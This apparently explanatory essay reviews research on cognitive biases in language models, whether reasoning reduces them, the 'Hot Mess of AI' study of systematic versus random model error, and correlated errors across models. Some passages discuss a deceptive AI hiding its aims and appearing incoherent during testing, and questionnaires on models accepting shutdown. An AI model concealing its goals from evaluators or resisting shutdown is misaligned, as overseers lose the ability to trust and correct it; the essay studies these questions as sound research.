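Kraishan chose 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, and ran them on seven models from four families: Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking switched off. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen3 reasoning model, so their counterparts were separately trained models. Each model answered each version of each test ten times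 at every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The bias score compares the average answers to the two versions:

*s* = *k* × (treatment mean − control mean) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually err. Suppose the marketing manager's options run from 1 (0%) to 11 (100%), and the model's average answer is 5.0 without the anchor and 6.6 with it. The anchor of 87% should pull answers upwards, so *k* is +1 and the score is (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = 0.16. The model's average allocation has risen from 40% to 56%, a shift of 16% of the scale.

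Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (fragments of text) on the thinking, then recorded how many tokens the models actually used.

| Model | Thinking off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

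The limits had little effect. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting, because the service relaying the requests converted all three limits to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its calls. An experimenter who relied on the requested limits would have believed that GPT-5.1 thought for up to eight times as long in some conditions as in others.

### No sign that thinking helped

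Kraishan compared the absolute values of the models' scores. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 larger than their counterparts', a difference that was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157). Even at the favourable end of this interval, thinking would reduce the average bias by only about 4%.

More thinking did not reliably reduce the bias in any of the four reasoning models. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one that thought longer when given a higher thinking limit. Its bias changed by 0.003 for each doubling of the tokens it used, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly when it thought, but the experiment essentially compared no thinking with about 117 tokens of thinking, which is fewer than 100 words.

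These results are limited evidence about long deliberation, because none of Kraishan's models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any test. The reasoning model that got stuck on Zaid's rent wrote more than 14,000. Kraishan's models were also well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026.

Another problem with measuring bias by the size of the score is that random error also makes the score larger. Suppose a model has no bias, but its answers typically vary by two options on an eleven-option scale. The averages of ten control answers and ten treatment answers will usually differ by chance, giving a score of about 0.07 in either direction. If longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, as other experiments suggest, it could reduce bias without changing these scores.

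### Errors in the opposite direction

When Kraishan took the signs into account, only anchoring ran in the human direction.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Drift towards a number they have just met | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the wording changes | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
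| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation | Put more into a failing project because of what they have already spent | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Judge events more likely if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

The anchoring effect was large and consistent, with an average score 1.89 standard deviations above zero (*d* = 1.89). The effects for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were in the opposite direction in all seven models, but only the framing result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained human biases out of the models so thoroughly that the models now overcorrect.

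Overcorrection is still a systematic error. The two versions of a test are meant to contain the same relevant facts, so an unbiased model would score zero, and −0.336 is further from zero than anchoring's +0.163. Overcorrection may also mislead a supervisor who expects human errors. For example, negative wording might make a model rate a plan 60 when the right rating is 50. A supervisor who assumes the wording made the model too pessimistic, as it would a person, might then add 10 and end up with 70.

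Loss aversion is a doubtful example, because Kraishan notes that someone who cared only about average winnings would show the same reversal. If so, the two versions differ in average winnings, and the model's shift may not be an error.

The agreement among the seven models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same five tests for each bias. Kraishan argues that chance in the selection of tests would not make all seven models lean the same way, but it could if the selected tests happened to be unusual.

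The signs of the scores need checking. The benchmark's formula, as Weerasekara and colleagues give it, takes the control answer's distance from a reference value, subtracts the treatment answer's distance, and multiplies the result by *k*. Kraishan's formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. When the reference value is zero, the two formulas give opposite signs. For example, if *k* is +1 and a model's average falls from option 7 in the control version to option 5 in the treatment version, the benchmark's score is (7 − 5)/7 = +0.29, while Kraishan's is (5 − 7)/10 = −0.2.

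Kraishan reports applying *k* as the benchmark specifies and that a positive score always means a bias in the human direction. These statements could both be true only if the analysis corrected for the difference between the formulas at some step. If it didn't, some of the apparent reversals are human-like biases. Other researchers can check this because Kraishan has released the scored data. The comparison between more and less thinking is unaffected either way, because it ignores the signs of the scores.

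### Why other studies find less anchoring

Several researchers have found that reasoning helps somewhat. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which sellers could try to anchor the buyer with a high opening price. Reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring. Kraishan cites a comparison by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases.

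*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example, whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. Others followed an irrelevant remark, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table shows how often five of the models were clearly anchored.

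| Model | All questions | Questions with an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 22.0% | 5.0% |

The two reasoning models did best overall, but DeepSeek-R1 was only about two percentage points ahead of GPT-4o, and slightly behind it on irrelevant numbers. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking. The gap between the smallest model and GPT-4o was much larger, and neither of those is a reasoning model.

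The studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kraishan's main comparison combines six biases. On anchoring alone, the Qwen3 reasoning model scored lowest (0.11) and Claude without thinking scored highest (0.20). This is only weak evidence, because Kraishan found no reliable link between anchoring and the number of tokens used.

The type of question probably matters too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models resist anchors when they are confident and give way when they are unsure, whether or not their answers are accurate. Thinking longer about the number of fjords in Norway may help a model recall something relevant and become more confident. It may help less with setting a marketing budget, because there is no correct answer to recall.

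Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, show that measured bias can vary widely with the test used. They gave six models pairs of software-engineering dilemmas that differed only in wording meant to trigger a bias, and counted how often the wording changed the decision. The average rate ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by how it turned out. For anchoring, every model changed its decision in more than 11% of the dilemmas written by a DeepSeek model, but in almost none of those written by two OpenAI models.

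The researchers also found that five of the eight biases grew stronger when a dilemma took more logical steps to solve. They conclude that longer reasoning is not enough to prevent bias, but they varied the difficulty of the problems rather than the amount of thinking.

A larger version of Kraishan's experiment could settle most of the disagreement. Researchers would need to use current models that can think for anywhere from zero to tens of thousands of tokens, and record how much the models actually think. They should also include both factual questions and matters of judgement, say clearly when an anchor is random, and separate a steady shift from random variation. Above all, they would need roughly 530 tests instead of 30 to narrow the confidence interval from about ±0.04 to ±0.01. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark already has 1,000 tests for each bias.

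### Instructions that try to remove bias

Kraishan also tried to reduce anchoring by telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five tests, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect. The result just missed statistical significance (p = .057). Five tests are too few to be sure the instruction helps, because five random changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16.

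Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, which increased rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for comparing gambles to the instructions did not help. Adding a summary of common human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29%, possibly because the summary acted as a description of how to answer.

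Other plausible instructions have also backfired. Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Telling the models to think carefully slightly increased anchoring in both. Giving Llama useful background knowledge increased the share of questions on which it was anchored from 35% to 51%. The best method, which had the model set a standard for its answer and then think again, reduced Llama's share to 25% but had no effect on Qwen.

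### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes make better estimates if they guess more than once and average the guesses. In November 2026, Jhang tested a version of this on six model configurations, including newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models gave either one answer or five weighted estimates in a single reply. One question was how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a local birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one answer. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

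Asking a model for five estimates did not consistently reduce anchoring. Jhang measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if a random number has no effect on the model's estimate and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. The index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3 8B, a small model, but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model.

Of 45 tests Jhang specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect, and some of those effects were harmful. Only one was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered important. Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error by almost 11 percentage points, probably because estimates can't exceed 100%, so any variation puts some of them below it.

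The five estimates come from one reply, so they are not independent. Some of the newer models hardly needed help, because their single answers to base-rate problems like the Harvard one were already close to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol also showed little anchoring, but it already knew many of the answers, so Jhang dropped that model's anchoring tests.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to alter a model's processing directly. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with its activity on prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted the average difference, a list of numbers, from the model's activity while it answered. This technique, called steering, reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% in two large models from Meta and Alibaba, neither of which is a reasoning model.

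The researchers first tried putting warnings in the prompt. Warning models against favouring the first option in a list worked well, but warning them about errors of judgement such as anchoring lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Steering reduced errors of judgement, but it also lowered average scores across 25 tests of general ability, by less than one percentage point for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and by 19 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

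Steering may not have removed anything specific to bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted random directions, which reduced bias almost as much. The directions they had derived did better by only 1.6%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from disturbing the model in general.

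## Whether AI failures are systematic or random

Asking a model the same question many times and combining the answers helps only if its errors are largely random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured how much of the error in several language models was systematic (bias) and how much was random (variance). Many safety researchers worry about a capable system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. The paper's title, *The Hot Mess of AI*, refers to the alternative, a system whose failures don't serve any consistent goal.

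### Variance as a share of error

The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times, and the correct answer is A. Both are right four times. The first model answers B the other six times, while the second gives B, C and D twice each.

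To apply the formula, we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance from A to any wrong answer is 1² + 1² = 2. Each model is wrong 60% of the time, so its average squared error is 1.2. The first model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared distance from A is the squared bias, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 of the error is variance.

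| | Repeats one wrong answer | Scatters its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A 4, B 6 | A 4, B 2, C 2, D 2 |
| Error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Most common answer | B (wrong) | A (right) |

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model makes fewer errors. If the first model improved to eight right answers out of ten and still chose B the other two times, its error would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, but its error-incoherence would double from 0.40 to 0.80.

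This example uses the Brier score, extended to several options. The paper's main multiple-choice results use a related formula based on logarithms, and Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both.

### What the tests found

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-Bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software and small programs called unit tests check the fixes, and safety questionnaires, which ask, for example, whether a model would accept being shut down. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

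Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much a model wrote, or how many actions it took, before it finished. The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of these attempts in every kind of test. Models were also less accurate on the questions that took longer, so difficulty might have explained the rise. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

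By contrast, a larger thinking budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had no consistent effect on how scattered errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy MMLU questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became more scattered with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

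The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than others. An ordinary optimiser took small steps down the bowl from 20,000 random starting points, and the networks learned to predict each step from the current position, with all numbers written as digits.

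The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. An error in one step changed where the next step started. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

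RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study and proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a consistent tendency. He added that trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones.

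RobertM's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Every training example supported the same correct goal, so nothing in the experiment would have trained the networks to pursue a wrong one. The networks also always chose the most probable next digit, so the variance was between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. The experiment is good evidence that small errors are hard to eliminate from a long sequence of steps, but it shows little about which goals a large language model will acquire.

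### Whether the measure captures incoherence

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used without "error" in front of it. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective. On the paper's measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent on the same measure, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM saw no reason to be reassured about the second model's goals.

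Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but argued that the nearly perfect model would still be less worrying than one with consistent errors, because its unwanted behaviour would differ between copies and over time. This is reasonable, since inconsistent errors are less likely to form a plan. But the measure doesn't show whether the remaining errors are dangerous, and a single error can be enough to cause some disasters.

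In response to the criticism, one of the study's authors suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" in a comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player's choices would vary. This doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, where each question has one right answer, but it would make the measure misleading for bargaining or war games.

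A coherent model can still give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. This could reflect confusion about its own survival or indifference to a forced choice.

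### Size and the share of error

RobertM also argued that the paper exaggerated its evidence on model size. In four of the five groups of MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size showed a clear increase in incoherence. These were the experiment with small networks and a survey in which five people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Both are weak evidence about large language models, and the survey measured people's impressions. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship with size "inconsistent", which is fair.

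Graham and colleagues found that when a model's most common answer is correct, the logarithmic formula counts nearly all of its error as variance, however rarely it errs. In their invented examples, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, compared with 0.125 for a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. The score can therefore rise simply because a model has become more accurate.

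The Brier version has a milder form of the same problem, as the improvement from 0.40 to 0.80 showed. The problem also affects the software tests. If an agent passes a unit test with probability *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its error-incoherence on that test equals *q*, the pass rate.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. So larger models gave more consistent answers overall, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. The finding about length is harder to explain this way, because models were generally less accurate when they reasoned for longer, and lower accuracy should have lowered the score.

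### Length or difficulty

Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not rule out an explanation offered by another critic. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more scattered answers because of the questions themselves, whatever model was answering.

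The correlation between length and scattered errors is extremely robust, as Sohl-Dickstein says, but the paper's experiment with thinking budgets is evidence against length being the cause. Models that were allowed to think for longer became slightly more consistent. A more likely explanation is that a model writes more when it has trouble settling on an answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) suggests that thinking makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with thinking on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Thinking raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. The result also held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong in both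 modes. However, a model's longest attempts are the most scattered.

Sohl-Dickstein expects future models' errors to be more random because those models will take on longer tasks. But if difficulty rather than length causes the randomness, a better model may make hardly any errors on a task that produces scattered errors today, however many steps the task takes.

### What random errors reveal about goals

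Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objected that they had assumed away the possibility of a deceptive AI, one that hides its real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would fit the framework as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want.

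That answer is correct about the definition but doesn't solve the measurement problem. RobertM replied elsewhere in the discussion that such an AI could look friendly and incoherent during testing. An AI with a hidden goal would also have little reason to make consistent errors on chemistry questions.

A commenter, David Johnston, made a more modest case for the study. He argued that if AI systems became skilled at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence against that story. Johnston called it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems, which seems about right. Hägele and colleagues accept that it is still a problem if AI systems pursue badly chosen goals that developers did train for.

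### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published the original measurement on 2026 models, but several newer studies run each task more than once, which gives a rough indication of how much of the failure is random. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, ran each task three times. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Share of imperfect tasks that were solved at least once |
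|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 58% |

An imperfect task here is one the model failed at least once. The newer models were more reliable, but more of their remaining failures were on tasks they could sometimes do. Another attempt might fix such a failure, if someone can recognise the successful attempt.

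More recent models still fail some tasks every time. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, GPT-6 Astra attempted 20 tasks three times each. It solved eight every time, failed four every time and had mixed results on the other eight. Claude Fable 5.1 solved seven every time, failed six every time and had mixed results on seven. If we apply the pass-or-fail formula and correct for having only three attempts, variance accounts for about 35% of GPT-6 Astra's error and 23% of Fable's. These figures are very rough because the sample is small and the noise in the tasks changed between attempts. The formula also counts failures on tasks beyond a model's ability as bias.

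An average score can stay steady even when scores on single tasks vary a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in three runs of *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering problems, using the same supporting software. But across seven such set-ups, its best and worst scores on a single task over three runs typically differed by about 15 points.

Graham and colleagues tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, 175 clear questions 20 times each. One question was whether it was all right to drive home after four beers. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of the questions produced no contradictory answers. The researchers chose questions that a sensible model should answer consistently, so the results don't show that the models are consistent on difficult work. They also don't measure accuracy, because a model could give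 the same wrong answer 20 times.

### What pooling can repair

Taking the most common of several answers can raise or lower a model's accuracy. The two invented models at the start of this section are each right 40% of the time. If each answered a question 101 times, the most common answer would be right about 99% of the time for the model with scattered errors, but only about 2% of the time for the model that repeats B.

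Similarly, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini scored 78.5 when it answered each question about a video clip once, but 77.4 when the researchers took a majority vote of three runs. The runs tended to share misreadings, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

Averaging also leaves systematic error in numerical estimates. In *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026), models including GPT-6.1 Sol estimated figures for American neighbourhoods and for the smaller areas within them. The estimates for the smaller areas did not add up to those for the whole, even after averaging over repeated runs. The researchers simulated models that were perfectly consistent except for random variation, and none of these had mismatches as large as those in the real models' averaged answers.

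Errors that a model repeats every time are also the hardest to notice. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and then collected 15 more answers to each one. As models grew, errors that varied between answers became much rarer, while errors that appeared in every answer stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Checking for disagreement between answers detected the varying errors well, but was often no better than guessing for the repeated ones.

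Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to work better than a simple majority vote. Althoubi compared the two in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and found no statistically significant improvement in any of them. Turning thinking on reduced the need to pool answers, cutting the share of problems on which most answers were wrong from about 37% to 14%.

The remedy for systematic errors is to find the pattern and correct it, as with Estimator A's offset. For example, an auditor who noticed the double counting in the video test could tell the model to check for it or have a person review similar cases. An auditor can't write such a rule for random errors, because the next one may be different.

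### When there is only one attempt

Neither remedy helps much with a single action that can't be undone, such as a large payment to the wrong account. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about long tasks, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next and the agent usually can't return to the start.

An agent could generate 32 plans before acting and carry out the most common one. This would reduce random errors in the plan, but not errors that most of the plans share or slips made while carrying it out. Correcting a systematic error beforehand requires earlier examples of it, which don't exist when an agent takes a new kind of action for the first time.

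Rehearsing in a copy of the real system helps more but may not reveal every risk. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between agents that reach the same outcome each time and agents that take the same path to it. An agent could repair a program in every rehearsal, then take a different path with a harmful side effect when it works on the real program. Even if rehearsals are perfectly realistic, an agent that fails one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of completing ten of them without a failure.

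## Different models, the same mistakes

Repeated answers from one model share its systematic errors. Asking a different model can correct only the errors that the two don't share, and models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the best case in 1785. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. With nine such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no matter how many judges there are.

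### How many opinions a panel is worth

Most real panels fall between these extremes. The correlation between two advisers' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Suppose *n* advisers each have errors with variance *V*, and every pair of advisers has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then:

*V* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent advisers would have a variance of *V*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

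*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3/2.54, or about 1.2.

| Correlation | 3 advisers | 9 advisers | 100 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of independent advisers can't exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.77 a hundred advisers are hardly better than three. The formula also ignores any constant offset that the advisers share, because such an offset doesn't affect the correlation.

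### Three forecasters with similar errors

The 0.77 figure comes from a forecasting test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a 70% forecast of something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

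The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the mean rose slightly, to 0.781, when Spiro excluded 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models grows. The same formula gives 1.18 for three models.

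Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between people's errors typically ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing the models with that range probably makes them look more alike than they are, because errors measured this way include luck. Suppose two people forecast fair coin tosses and both say 50% every time. Their errors are identical, so the correlation is 1, although neither has made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on Spiro's questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If we treat the crowd's score as a rough measure of luck, luck alone would give the models' errors a correlation of about 0.5. A fair comparison would need people's correlations on the same questions.

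The effective number is still the right measure of how much averaging helps, since averaging can't remove luck either. But only part of the 0.77 reflects mistakes a better forecaster could have avoided.

### Whether the errors spread to people

In the second part of the study, Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 179 questions were open both before and after the launch. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after January 2023.

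The crowd had moved towards the forecasts the three models later gave (*r* = 0.20), but it might just have been moving towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the eventual outcome, the crowd's remaining movement towards the models' forecast was about 2.3% of the gap between that forecast and its own old one (*p* = .36). The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are consistent with no influence or a small one. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four.

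The test also came very early, when forecasters had been able to use ChatGPT for only about two months and none of the three models in the study existed yet. Metaculus users are practised forecasters, and their crowd forecast was far more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. The result is weak evidence about people who consult AI on subjects they don't know well.

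A third analysis suggests that the influence may have run the other way. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors on five topics, such as health and technology, already correlated with the models' (*r* = 0.87). Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. But five topics are very few, and a run of unexpected events in one would push the crowd's and the models' errors in the same direction. If Spiro is right, someone who checks a model's forecast may share its bias even if they have never used AI.

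### Correlated but accurate

A correlation shows how similar two sets of errors are, but not how large they are. If three models are each off by only one percentage point, it hardly matters that their errors are correlated.

AI forecasters have improved a good deal since the models in Spiro's study. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best forecasting bots, which are programs built around language models. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = .935). On Metaculus's scale, if the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 60%, a lead of 0.26 would mean the professionals gave it about 60.2%. In the second quarter of 2025 they led by 20 points, which would mean they gave it about 73%.

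Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the tie between teams doesn't mean that the bots have caught up individually. But in a separate comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now probably match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the top ten did. Most of the extra bots were weaker, and a large team can cancel its members' errors only if those errors differ.

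A weaker forecaster can be worth including if its errors are different enough from the others'. Suppose forecasters A and B each have a mean squared error of 100, no bias, and errors with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their forecasts reduces the error only to 95. Forecaster C has a mean squared error of 150, but its errors are uncorrelated with A's. Averaging A and C reduces the error to 62.5.

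*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports a similar result with real models on Metaculus questions from 2025. With a budget of five forecasts per question, the best plan spread them over four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors were the least like the others'. Developers can also vary what the models read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models revise their forecasts more usefully when they read different material than when they all read the same material.

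### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of luck, because each has a right answer from the start. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
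| Same wrong option | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice | 33% | 13% |

Helm and HuggingFace are public rankings of models. The measure of agreement counts only questions that both models got wrong, so two good models don't look alike merely because both know the answers. The agreement expected by chance is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.

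In the HuggingFace data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for two with the same underlying architecture, other things being equal. Agreement also rose with accuracy. In the Helm data, the researchers' formula predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

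The best models are therefore the least useful as checks on one another, at least for the errors they still make. Kim and colleagues' data don't show why. Developers may train these models on much the same text, or the models may be converging on the same ways of solving problems.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having models vote on answers improves results. Fifteen models answered 305 legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

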